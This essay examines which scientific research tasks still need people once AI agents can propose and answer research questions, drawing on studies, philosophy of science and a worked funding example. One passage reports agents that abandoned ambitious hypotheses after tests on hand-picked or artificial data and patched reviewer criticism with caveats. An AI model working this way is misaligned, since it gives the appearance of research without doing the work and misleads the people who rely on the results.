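# Human roles in science when AI can both generate and answer research questions

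## How research divides into tasks, and which of them AI now does

In scientific research, people choose a question that nobody can yet answer, collect evidence or construct a proof, and publish the result so that others can test it. Computers have done parts of this work since the 1960s, when DENDRAL, a program from Stanford University, inferred the structure of molecules from chemical measurements. In the 2000s, a robot called Adam carried out the whole research cycle in a small area of yeast genetics, forming hypotheses, running experiments to distinguish between them, and revising the probability of each. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) counts Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way.

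Adam could do only what its builders had prepared it for. The systems of the 2020s are far more general. They are built on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text. The most useful for research are AI agents, which are models that carry out many steps by themselves, using tools such as code, databases or laboratory equipment. Agents now propose research questions, meaning questions precise enough for an investigation to answer, and they also carry out the investigations. Anyone who runs a laboratory, awards grants or plans a scientific career therefore has to work out which parts of research still need a person, and why.

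### The ten tasks

It helps to take research apart first. A project involves roughly these tasks:

1. Setting aims: deciding what a field, a laboratory or a public programme wants to know or achieve.
2. Proposing and ranking questions: turning an aim into research questions and estimating which will repay the effort.
3. Assigning them: deciding which people or AI systems work on which question, and with what resources.
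4. Gathering data or, in mathematics, constructing proofs.
5. Checking whether the data, the analysis or the proof is correct.
6. Selecting, from the correct results, the few that deserve other people's attention.
7. Interpreting: working out what a result means for theory and for people's lives.
8. Answering for the work: standing behind it, correcting it, taking the blame if it does harm.
9. Training successors.
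10. Funding.

Real projects repeat these tasks and do them out of order. Funding is last on this list, but it determines from the start what scientists can attempt. Scientists also often realize what their question really is only when they see the data.

"Judgement" in research can mean two things. Research judgement, or "research taste", is skill at predicting which questions, methods or next steps will prove fruitful. A judgement of value is a decision about what is worth knowing or doing. Research judgement can be shown to be wrong when a promising experiment leads nowhere, but no experiment can show that a rare disease deserved less attention than dark matter. Direction, which means deciding which questions to pursue and what the findings mean for people, draws on both.

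### What AI did by December 2026

AI did the tasks in the middle of the list much better than those at either end. On aims, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents at the company that carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People there still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or pause a system. King likewise finds that current AI systems rarely decide for themselves which scientific problems are important.

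Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents for biomedicine, proposes research questions by generating hypotheses, debating them and ranking them. Agents also divide the parts of a job among themselves, but people mostly decide which jobs to give them.

AI contributes most to gathering evidence and constructing proofs. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled an 80-year-old conjecture in pure mathematics, as The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* recounts. An agent can now draw unpublished conclusions from open neuroscience data in minutes. Self-driving laboratories choose, run and analyse experiments within limits that people set. Robots handle most routine operations in chemistry and biology, while a technician loads plates, replaces pipette tips and fixes faults.

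How quickly results can be checked varies by field. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Biology has no check that quick, but Eve, Adam's successor, has helped to retest claims from the cancer literature. King reports significant evidence that 43 of the claims were repeatable, and evidence that 22 held up under changed conditions. Peer reviewers, who help select which papers journals publish, increasingly use AI, even where the journal forbids it, according to The Transmitter. AI agents also interpret their own results, with uneven success.

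AI systems are not accountable for their work. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) point out that AI systems stake no reputation on their claims and that no profession can sanction them as it sanctions its members. AI can teach, at least in small ways. In a 2018 experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, which King describes, people could not reliably work out a rule from examples, but they could apply it to new cases once a machine-learning program had given them the rule. People still allocate money, for now.

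### Why progress is fastest where a computer can check the answer

A task is verifiable if a computer can check success quickly and accurately. For example, software can check whether a formal proof is valid or whether a new program runs faster than the old one. Open-ended tasks have no such check. They include deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognising that an approach has failed and starting again.

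The difference matters because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a scorer rates each one, and training adjusts the model to make whatever led to high scores more likely. When the scorer is a program, this cycle can repeat quickly and needs no human examples, so human skill doesn't limit how good the model can become. The cycle is much slower if an expert has to judge each attempt or the result takes years to appear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives choosing a new research direction as an example of a task where success is too ill-defined or too slow to confirm.

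*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks. Part of its evidence is an experiment reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers on AI, with six days and $3,000 of model use per question. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would. The agents did all the engineering, surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

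The agents' opening hypotheses resembled the authors' own, so they didn't fail for lack of ideas. But they dropped the ambitious hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half their budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws the human graders later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had their own answers to defend, knew that an AI had written the work. A repeat of one project with a different model failed in much the same ways, but newer models have come out since.

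METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar split across a wider range of tasks and published its results in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America, some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations designed by AI models to be useful. Verifiability can't fully explain the split, because code is among the easiest work to check, yet some coding tasks are still hard. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models.

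Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI not improving at it. Todd treats verifiability as a matter of degree and says that training on a task that is slow to score still works but takes longer. Todd estimates that AI is a couple of years behind on such tasks. As one example, Todd cites a benchmark in which models try to match experts' ratings of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Models would draw level in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continues. Todd acknowledges that research taste may be improving more slowly than most abilities.

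These positions are closer than they sound. If ability grows exponentially, a constant two-year delay produces an ever larger gap in ability, so the gap can widen even while AI keeps improving at the tasks where it lags. The main disagreement is over whether tests like the philosophy benchmark measure the skills research needs. Rating someone else's argument is a narrower skill than noticing early in a project that it is unlikely to succeed. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues comes closer to testing that second skill, and it is the one that most needs repeating with current models.

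### Absolute and comparative advantage

Suppose AI does draw level everywhere, and then pulls ahead. It doesn't follow that people have nothing to contribute. A worker has an absolute advantage in a task by doing it better than another worker does. A worker has a comparative advantage by giving up less of other output to do it, and someone who is worse at everything can still have that. Take an AI agent and a scientist who can each spend a day on data analyses or on designs for experiments:

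| Worker | Analyses in a full day | Designs in a full day |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 20 | 10 |
| Scientist | 2 | 5 |

The agent is faster at both tasks, which gives it the absolute advantage in each. But in the time each takes to make one design, the agent could do two analyses and the scientist only 0.4 of one, so the scientist has the comparative advantage in designs. If the laboratory needs five designs a day and the agent makes them, the agent spends half its day designing and completes ten analyses in the other half. The scientist completes two, for a total of twelve. If the scientist makes the designs instead, the agent completes twenty analyses, which raises the total by eight.

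All of this assumes that the agent's time is scarce. Working alone, the agent would deliver the five designs and ten analyses, so the scientist's day is worth ten analyses, or half a day of the agent's time. Once that half-day costs less than the scientist's daily wage, the laboratory does better to rent more agent time than to pay the scientist, even though the comparative advantage in the table is unchanged. The price of agent time is not yet negligible. Udinmwen reports that AI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents.

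### Four reasons to keep a person in a task

Scarcity is one of four reasons for a human role. Different events would end each one, so it helps to know which applies.

The simplest reason to have people do a task is that they perform it better than AI. This reason no longer holds once fair tests show that AI does the task at least as well, and those tests should include people and AI working together. King cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, which found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When AI alone outperformed people, adding a person often made the result worse, so keeping someone on as a safeguard can lower the quality of the work.

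The cost reason in the table above is that people are worth using while AI capacity is scarce. It stops applying when adding capacity for a task costs less than using a person. Capacity includes robots as well as computing, so the reason may stop applying at very different times in a mathematics department and an animal laboratory.

Other decisions need people because they have authority only if people make them. Heidari and Mohseni, who assume throughout that AI is better than people at the core tasks of science, compare choosing research priorities to an election. Even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty, its prediction could not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. More accurate AI would not remove this reason for a human role. Communities could remove it by giving AI systems the standing to make such decisions and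 answer for them, and Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that communities have changed their rules of membership before. Meanwhile, AI can draft the agenda and make routine choices, provided that people set the standards and can really reject a proposal. People who approve proposals they have no real ability to assess or reject have authority in name only.

One reason for people to do a research task themselves is to understand the result. A finding is verified if it has passed accepted checks, even if no one can explain it. It is understood if people can also explain, defend and contest it. Heidari and Mohseni argue that science exists partly to produce understood findings, and that a community must keep up the skills this takes. This reason no longer applies to a single task if people could understand the result just as well, and stay just as capable, without doing the task themselves. It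 would stop applying to research as a whole only if people stopped wanting to understand the world they act on. Heidari and Mohseni concede that money spent on explaining a treatment that already works can't be spent on finding another.

### Two lists of human roles

The Transmitter's essay, which compares the change ahead to the mechanisation of textile work, names five roles that remain for human scientists and attaches an end condition to each. Set against the four reasons, the list looks like this:

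| Role | When the essay expects it to end | Reason it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Direction: choosing questions and allocating resources | AI knows better than people which questions people want answered | Performance |
| Conceptual refinement: making a vague question precise | AI surpasses people at this kind of reasoning | Performance |
| Experiments | Robots become better than people at physical experiments | Performance |
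| Validation: confirming that the analysis supports the stated conclusion | Readers trust AI more than people to separate truth from hype | Performance, as readers perceive it |
| Filtration: judging which papers are worth reading | Readers trust AI more than people to guide them | Performance, as readers perceive it |

Nearly every item on the essay's list depends on how well AI performs the task. That seems right for experiments, although cost would still be a reason to use people if a capable robot were expensive. For choosing the direction of research, performance is not the only consideration. An AI that knew exactly which questions people wanted answered would meet the essay's condition, but Heidari and Mohseni would reply that knowing what people want is not the same as people deciding it. People may also still have a role in refining concepts after AI meets the essay's condition for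 that task. The essay observes that in neuroscience even "correlation" has several definitions, and the choice among them can change the answer. People who took no part in that choice may misread the answer.

According to the essay, humans will stop doing validation and filtration when readers come to trust AI to do them. But readers may trust AI before it is reliable, or keep preferring human reviewers long after AI has become more reliable. A laboratory would do better to watch error rates. Two of the ten tasks, answering for the work and training successors, don't appear among the essay's five roles, though authority and understanding matter most for them. The essay adds that finding out what patients and their families need most "might always require a human touch", but it gives no reason for this and no condition under which the human role would end.

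King's August 2026 survey lists the strengths of machines and people rather than their roles. Machines are comparatively strong at searching enormous spaces of hypotheses, keeping many alternatives open, using formal proof systems and monitoring experiments without tiring. People are comparatively strong at choosing important questions, noticing when a problem is framed wrongly, improvising in unfamiliar surroundings, appreciating anomalies, inventing instruments and accepting responsibility for consequences. King calls these "present tendencies rather than permanent boundaries" and compares them to chess, where a human partner improved the play of early programs but could later be useless or even a handicap.

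King expects the whole list to change but doesn't say what would change any one item, so it is harder to plan with than the essay's five conditions. The list also mixes skills with responsibility. A better robot could overtake people at improvising in the laboratory, but better performance alone wouldn't let a machine take over responsibility, which depends on whom other people are prepared to hold to account. King's rule for dividing the work allows for this difference because accountability and demonstrated competence are separate criteria in it.

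## Deciding what science is for and who has the authority to decide

Setting aims is the first of the ten tasks, and many writers on AI reserve it for people. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez and colleagues (2026) accept that AI can do much of what scientists now do, but hold that framing meaningful questions "remains deeply human". In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) imagine artificial scientists that explore the universe without human input, but still expect people to set the grand directions and allocate resources.

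Claims like these can mean three different things:

- The prediction claim: AI cannot tell what people value.
- The authority claim: AI may know perfectly well what people value, but it has no standing to decide for them.
- The engagement claim: research has value only because people take part in it.

Better AI could prove the prediction claim wrong but not the other two, so anyone who keeps a person in charge of the aims of science should know which claim they are relying on.

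### Can AI predict what people value?

In January 2025, the prediction that computers would struggle to identify research questions still looked strong. Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues gave reasons for it in *Automating the practice of science*. Scientists draw on peers' opinions, news articles and funding announcements, which can be hard for a machine to obtain and process. Some scientific goals are also subjective, which makes them hard to turn into a well-defined objective for a computer.

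Language models have weakened both reasons. Opinions, news and funding calls are mostly text, which these models handle best. A model can also learn a preference from examples without anyone defining it. In a project called SciMuse, Krenn's group asked more than 100 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society how interesting they found AI-generated research ideas. Krenn and Champion now have more than 4,000 rated ideas and still can't explain what makes one interesting, but a model wouldn't need that explanation to predict the ratings.

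In *A beginning for mathematics*, the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) imagines a machine that has a good sense of what mathematicians find interesting, answers many of their most pressing questions and asks deeper ones. Litt thinks human mathematicians would still be needed, because the machine's answers would not by themselves produce human understanding. The need for human understanding seems a safer reason to keep humans in mathematics than a skill AI may soon acquire.

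Even excellent models would have difficulty predicting which research people want, because people often have no settled preference about a research question until they have heard about it and argued over it. Few people, for example, have a view on how to divide research money between ageing and antibiotic resistance. A model would have to predict what they would want after a discussion, which may depend on who speaks and what they say. If a fair discussion could end in several ways, there is no single right answer to predict, so people have to hold the discussion to settle the question.

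### Braverman on people as the reference point

Mathematicians have had to face the question of what matters in their field sooner than most scientists, because AI can now prove so much. Braverman (2026) argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that difficulty used to spare them from deciding. A result counted if it broke through a famous barrier or moved the field towards an established goal, so mathematicians could treat open talk of taste and prestige as an embarrassment. Once machines can clear technical barriers on demand, difficulty no longer shows which results deserve attention, and people have to decide that deliberately.

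All theorems are equally true, and most have no direct practical use, so Braverman holds that a theorem's significance comes from the value people assign to it. Outsiders often accuse mathematicians of moving the goalposts when they change what they reward, but Braverman calls this part of the job. If alchemy suddenly made gold easy to produce, nobody would blame appraisers for lowering its value. AI can help explore and evaluate questions, but people are the reference point for what is worth asking, and they would remain so even if AI became better at proposing questions.

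The fact that what matters to people depends on people doesn't settle who should judge it. A patient's health is a fact about the patient, but a doctor can often judge it better than the patient can. If mathematicians' values were facts like this, AI might come to know them better than mathematicians do. Braverman needs the stronger premise that people decide what to value and don't merely discover it. That premise is plausible for a theorem nobody will ever use, but less so for medicine, because a disease hurts the people who have it regardless of how important researchers think it is.

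*A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) contrasts two models of progress. In the checklist model, mathematics advances mainly by solving problems that people have listed as major. In the "generative encounter" model, progress is open-ended, and what counts as progress depends on a continuing negotiation about human purposes. AI can work through a checklist, but the second model requires someone to keep negotiating those purposes.

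It is also unclear which people should decide what science is for. Litt finds no consensus among mathematicians on their goals. Some want to solve problems, while others think of mathematics as play or poetry. Braverman would let each camp make its case and have the community decide how to combine their goals. For pure mathematics, that community might consist of mathematicians. But when taxpayers fund the research and patients depend on it, they also have a claim to take part.

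### An election whose result is already known

Heidari and Mohseni extend the authority claim to all of science. They assume that AI is better at the core tasks and, for the sake of argument, that it understands human values perfectly. They still require accountable people to judge which questions matter and what findings mean. They would give stakeholders, meaning human institutions and the communities that research affects, authority over the goals, priorities and uses of research, and give researchers authority over hypotheses, methods and interpretations. The two groups would share some decisions, such as how much evidence is enough when a mistake would have serious consequences. In an emergency, Heidari and Mohseni would allow research to proceed without the work of understanding its results, but they would still require accountable people to make the judgements about questions and findings.

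Heidari and Mohseni start from the philosopher Philip Kitcher's account of significance in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). As Keren (2013) explains in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, Kitcher reasons that science can't aim at all truths, since there are endless truths about the grains of sand on any beach. It aims at significant ones, and significance depends on people's interests and circumstances, so the facts alone can't determine a research agenda. Heidari and Mohseni add that people form their values partly by deliberating, and that an AI that announced the correct agenda would bypass that process. They compare this to an election whose winner is known in advance.

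The comparison works well because it keeps the outcome the same and removes only the vote, so anything that seems missing can't be accuracy. The comparison fits a national research budget better than a chemist's choice of next week's experiment. Heidari and Mohseni account for this difference by saving full deliberation for important decisions, as legislatures do.

Kitcher's ideal gives them less support than his account of significance. He calls science "well-ordered" when it pursues the research that ideal deliberators would choose. They would represent every perspective, learn from scientists what is possible, and revise their wishes in light of others' needs. Kitcher does not require anyone to actually hold this discussion. Larroulet Philippi (2019), in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, quotes his warning that imitating it across a whole population would probably be "an extraordinarily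 bad idea", because real discussions are flawed and costly. His aim is to find institutions that produce roughly the right results.

Larroulet Philippi distinguishes an ideal answer, which people could reach by any route, from an ideal procedure such as democracy, whose answer counts because people followed the procedure. Kitcher offers an ideal answer, so an AI that reproduced the ideal deliberators' choices would meet his standard without consulting anyone. Heidari and Mohseni, however, need an ideal procedure. They can take Kitcher's premise that human interests determine significance, but they need another argument that people must actually deliberate.

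Keren, who rejects Kitcher's ideal, suggests that some of the goods of democracy, such as self-government, don't seem to come from a merely hypothetical vote. Heidari and Mohseni make the same point when they appeal to collective self-determination and argue that a society governs its world only if its members decide together what to pursue.

### The case for an AI that aggregates preferences

The opposing case starts from how badly people set the agenda now. Keren mentions an estimate that only 10% of health research resources go to the diseases responsible for 90% of the world's disease burden. An AI could collect the preferences of millions of people, including those who would never attend a public meeting, and weight them equally, which would probably avoid that imbalance. If it moved money to neglected diseases years before a series of citizens' assemblies could, more people would die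 if the decision were left to the assemblies.

Accurate prediction would also undercut one common defence of democracy, which is that voting produces better policies than other methods. Keren replies to Kitcher that people can't reliably predict what an ideal procedure would choose, so imagining one is no substitute for voting. But Keren adds that if people could get democracy's good results by consulting a hypothetical vote, this would be a powerful argument against holding real ones. A sufficiently accurate AI would make that possible. The argument from self-government would remain, so much would depend on how highly people value governing themselves when another method would produce better results.

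Heidari and Mohseni welcome AI that aggregates preferences, as long as people keep control of the standards and can reject its proposals. They say people should also be able to give reasons for what they adopt, and should make any overrides openly. If current practice excludes most of the people affected, they argue, the remedy is to include them. They also value human direction as a check that is independent of the AI whose proposals it judges.

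Larroulet Philippi's main argument is that nobody can work out what ideal deliberators would choose, because they would have to speak for everyone, including people not yet born, and decide exactly which projects to support and how much to give each. If that is right, nobody can check whether an AI has worked it out. Pollsters build a track record by comparing their forecasts with election results, and an AI that predicts the results of deliberation would need real deliberations to build one. Even committed supporters of AI aggregation therefore have a reason to keep holding deliberations.

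The election comparison is incomplete, though, because voters can delegate decisions. Many democracies leave interest rates to a central bank under a mandate that the legislature can change. A legislature could also debate and adopt an AI system for allocating health research money, review it every four years, and keep the power to withdraw it. Heidari and Mohseni say that neither stakeholders' nor researchers' authority should pass to AI, but the comparison only supports rejecting a handover that nobody chose or that nobody can reverse. A central bank also has officials who must explain its decisions, and an AI allocator would need people to do the same.

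### How many people does authority require?

Even if the argument for human authority is right, it could save few scientific jobs. Setting priorities for public money requires voters and some representative body. Kitcher's deliberators also need scientists to tell them what is possible. AI could do this instead, but the deliberators would then learn about their options from the same source that ranked those options. To challenge what AI told them, they would need independent advisers in each field. That might mean thousands of people across all of science, far fewer than work in research today.

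The number of researchers needed is harder to estimate. In *Science and the Common Good*, Longino describes Kitcher's proposal as giving the public control over the agenda and applications of research but not its methods. Heidari and Mohseni also leave methods to researchers, and they want a named person to be accountable for each question pursued. But one researcher might be able to be accountable for a dozen projects that AI agents carry out.

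The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a different reason for having many scientists. The Cosmos Institute's *AI and the Republic of Science* explains that in his "Republic of Science", practitioners make independent judgements and adjust to one another, much as prices coordinate a market. On this view, no committee could direct science well, because its direction emerges from thousands of separate choices. But this argument is about performance, so it would no longer be a reason to prefer people if many AI agents with sufficiently different approaches coordinated as well as people do.

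Braverman's argument depends on many people taking part, because a community can be a credible reference point only when "plenty of people are actively doing the work". This follows from Braverman's claim about engagement.

### Does research need human engagement to have value?

Braverman thinks the value of mathematics lies in human engagement, whether people do it for insight, for the sport of solving problems or for love of the craft. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász instead wants to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whether the discoveries come from people, AI or both. Juhász thinks people should keep the ability to understand and explore mathematics, but shouldn't leave problems unsolved merely to protect a familiar way of working.

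The engagement claim doesn't hold for all research. A vaccine protects a child who knows nothing about it, and would do so just as well if AI had done all the research. The claim is more convincing for a theorem with no practical use, since a proof that nobody reads benefits hardly anyone. But people can engage with a theorem they didn't discover by studying an AI's proof, finding a shorter one or teaching it to students. The engagement claim therefore supports keeping many people active in mathematics, but it gives no reason to hold AI back so that people can find the answers first.

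### Which parts of Buccella's argument depend on AI's limits

In *Should We Expect AI to ‘Do’ Science?*, the philosopher Alessandra Buccella (2026) combines several of these ideas to argue that AI may never be able to automate science. Her argument begins with the premise that AI systems learn from datasets that people build rather than directly from the world. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and won its developers a Nobel Prize in 2024, depended on structures that scientists had already worked out. Buccella concludes that AlphaFold provides no new knowledge on its own and only makes the analysis of existing information more efficient.

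Buccella argues that scientists create knowledge as a community, through skilled practice and debate, using agreed standards that reflect social and political values. On this view, science is a source of authoritative knowledge only because of people's shared goals, experiences and aspirations, and fully automated science would be "a caricature of itself".

The part about learning rests largely on limits that AI has already passed. Adam, the yeast robot, tested its own hypotheses on real yeast in the 2000s. Buccella also says that AI lacks common sense and so can recommend unrealistic experiments, but better training can reduce that fault. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's model Claude. The formal proof is 17 million lines of code.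 It is new knowledge, because nobody had known whether the hypothesis was true. Claude did learn from human mathematics and work with a mathematician, but human scientists also depend on earlier work.

Buccella's point about communities doesn't depend on what AI can do, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Buccella draws. People have always done science together, but that doesn't show they always must. If authoritative knowledge has to meet standards that people have agreed on, people need to set those standards, including what counts as enough evidence, but they don't need to run every experiment. Read this way, the argument becomes a version of the authority claim and leaves most research tasks open to automation.

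### Choosing from a list that AI wrote

Authority also depends on the options people are given. A committee can carefully review every proposal it receives and still never see the question it would have preferred. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes one way this could happen. AI techniques rely on numerical signals such as rewards, which push research towards problems that people can quantify. Researchers who have a powerful tool then look for problems that suit it. Krenn and Champion similarly warn that hidden biases in the design of AI systems could leave whole areas of science unexplored.

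Human officials already shape decisions by drafting the options, but the problem grows if every funder consults the same few AI systems. Heidari and Mohseni recommend publicly governed or open models to keep the influence of AI companies accountable. That would help, but a public model can have blind spots too. People can still have real authority over an AI's list of questions if they can add to it, so a funder can take some questions from patients, clinicians or a differently built system. It can also protect itself by setting its standards before it sees the list.

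If a research agenda gets its authority from deliberation among the people it affects, most agendas today have little authority. According to American Scientist, Kitcher calls present practice "external elitism", in which scientists decide together with a privileged group of outsiders who control the money. A funder that replaced a closed panel of scientists with AI would lose people whom others can question, but hardly any public deliberation. The funder can't use the comparison with elections to defend the old panel unless it opens the panel to public deliberation.

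Sussman (2026) argues in *Only Anatevka* that mathematicians call understanding their most important value but have built incentives that don't match it, and that they blame AI companies for a conflict they partly created.

Keren would limit the public's authority over research. People are entitled, within limits, to decide how to use their own property, so a majority has no general right to direct everyone's research. On that view, a private foundation can set its own aims, but a public agency owes people a say because it spends their money.

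### A medical funder with 1,000 ranked questions

Suppose a public medical funder can support 40 projects, and an AI system sends it 1,000 research questions in ranked order. To rank them, the system needs some measure of benefit, such as the expected number of healthy years of life gained. Here are three of the questions, with invented figures and equal costs:

| Research question | Chance of a useful answer | Healthy years gained if useful | Expected healthy years | Score if years for the worst-off count double |
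|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which drug combination best controls high blood pressure? | 30% | 10,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Can an existing drug cure a parasitic disease common among poor farmers? | 10% | 20,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| What causes a rare disease that kills infants? | 20% | 5,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

If every healthy year counts equally, blood pressure comes first. If years gained by the worst-off count double, the parasitic disease comes first. If they count more than three times as much, the infant disease also overtakes blood pressure. Later results could show that the predicted chances and healthy years were wrong, but they couldn't show how much weight the worst-off should get.

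AI could predict which weight the public would choose, but someone would still have to decide whether to adopt it. As King says, AI can estimate how much an answer would reduce scientific uncertainty or enable further experiments, but it can't determine by itself which human needs come first. Even measuring benefit in healthy years is a value judgement, because it leaves out the value of knowledge for its own sake.

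The funder's other decisions divide in the same way:

| Decision | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Has someone already answered the question? | Fact | A literature search |
| What will the study cost, and how long will it take? | Prediction | Comparison with finished studies |
| Which questions would patients choose? | Prediction | Asking patients |
| Should the funder follow patients' choices? | Judgement of value | Deliberation |
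| How much should relief for today's patients count against cures for future ones? | Judgement of value | Deliberation |
| How many long shots should the funder support? | Both | Forecasts of success, and a decision on how much failure is acceptable |
| How much evidence should a trial produce before doctors change a treatment? | Both | Error rates, and a decision on which errors are worse |

The funder's board can't examine the whole list. Two seven-hour days of meetings come to 840 minutes, or about 50 seconds per question. The board would do better to choose its weights first, publish them, and have the AI rank the questions under several sets of weights that members could defend. Some questions will make the top 40 every time and most never will. If 80 others make it under only some of the weights, the board can give each of those about ten minutes. It should also look at a random sample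 from the bottom of the list, and at questions that patients and clinicians have sent in independently.

The approval rate would not necessarily reveal rubber-stamping, because a board that accepts the top 40 questions unchanged may have examined a good ranking and agreed with it. Heidari and Mohseni point out that nobody can observe whether a person really chose a question that AI had ranked first, so they want someone who can give reasons for the choice. To test for rubber-stamping, the funder's staff could, with the board's agreement, plant a few flawed questions near the top, such as one that researchers have already answered or one that the AI scored with the wrong weights. They could also ask a board member to explain, without the AI's summary at hand, why the question in 40th place beat the one in 41st.

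Other warning signs are easy to find in the records, such as written reasons from the board that paraphrase the AI's summaries, or default weights that nobody has changed since the system arrived. The funder should also check what would happen if the board rejected the list. If rejecting it would mean no grants that year, members would have no real power to refuse, even if they understood every question.

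Board members might also make the opposite mistake, giving a low ranking to a question because it threatens their own field and calling this a judgement of value. If the board records its reasons, others can challenge them. When a member's reason is that a project won't work, that is a prediction, and the funder can compare the board's predictions with the AI's over several years. If the board's are worse, it should leave the predictions to the AI and spend its time on the weights.

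## Proposing questions and judging which are promising

Once people have chosen an aim, someone has to turn it into research questions and estimate which will be worth the effort. That takes research judgement, and results can show who has more of it. Many people expect AI to propose the questions and scientists to pick the good ones. This would suit scientists, because their judgement would become more valuable as AI supplied more ideas.

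### The paper that MIT disowned

A paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), seemed to confirm this expectation. It described a US company with more than 1,000 researchers that introduced an AI tool for discovering materials. Toner-Rodgers reported that AI took over much of generating ideas, while scientists' skill at judging its suggestions became more valuable. Teams with the tool supposedly produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder.

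Toner-Rodgers posted the paper online in November 2024 and submitted it to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. No journal had published it, but the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service cited it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

MIT disowned the paper in May 2025. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom Toner-Rodgers had thanked in a footnote, had taken their doubts to the university, which held a confidential review. Student privacy law prevents MIT from publishing the outcome, but MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* includes a statement in which the two economists wrote that they had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT went public because the paper was already influencing projections about AI and science, according to the announcement that Slashdot reproduces.

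Those figures can no longer be used as evidence for or against AI. It could still be true that scientists' judgement becomes more valuable, but the claim needs other evidence, and the existing studies are less favourable to scientists.

### What happened when people carried out AI's ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested AI's ideas by having researchers carry them out. The ideas, all for new ways to prompt a language model, came from an earlier study of natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Experts in that study had rated AI's ideas as more novel than those of human experts.

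Each of 43 researchers received one idea at random to carry out, without learning its source. People had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers could adjust experimental details but not the method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

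| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

AI's ideas initially scored higher than human ideas on every measure, but ended up scoring lower on every measure. The evidence is firm that the AI ideas' scores fell more. The study shows that AI's lead disappeared, but the human ideas' final lead could be due to chance when each project is counted once, so it doesn't show that people had better ideas.

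When reviewers saw only the idea, they often assumed the method would work. Once they had results, they marked down methods that barely improved on simple alternatives, and noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Some AI ideas also required more work than anyone could do in three months. One called for recruiting native speakers of many languages to rate a model's answers, which reviewers found exciting, but the researcher who carried it out had to use automatic ratings instead. Automatic ratings replaced human studies in six AI ideas, but excluding those ideas from the analysis didn't change the conclusions.

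This reflects poorly on both the AI's ideas and the experts' judgment of them. An idea's score beforehand was mostly a weak guide to its score afterwards, and the AI ideas that reviewers had found most exciting tended to turn out less exciting than the rest. A laboratory that had scientists choose among AI proposals by reading them would have chosen badly. The study covered one narrow kind of idea, though, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now far behind the best models.

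There is less evidence of this kind for newer systems. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that takes a project from idea to finished paper. Its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, where reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6. The developers withdrew it, as planned, but the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it otherwise. One success in three at a workshop shows that AI can come up with a publishable idea, but not that it can do so reliably.

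*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compares AI's ideas with the choices that human researchers made in their papers. The ideas fully matched 24% of the checklist items about the research problem, but only 5% each of the items about the gap in earlier work, the motivation and the method. AI therefore finds the same broad problem as people more often than the same approach to it. Where the approaches differ, AI's might work better, but someone would have to try it to find out.

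### When AI can test its own ideas

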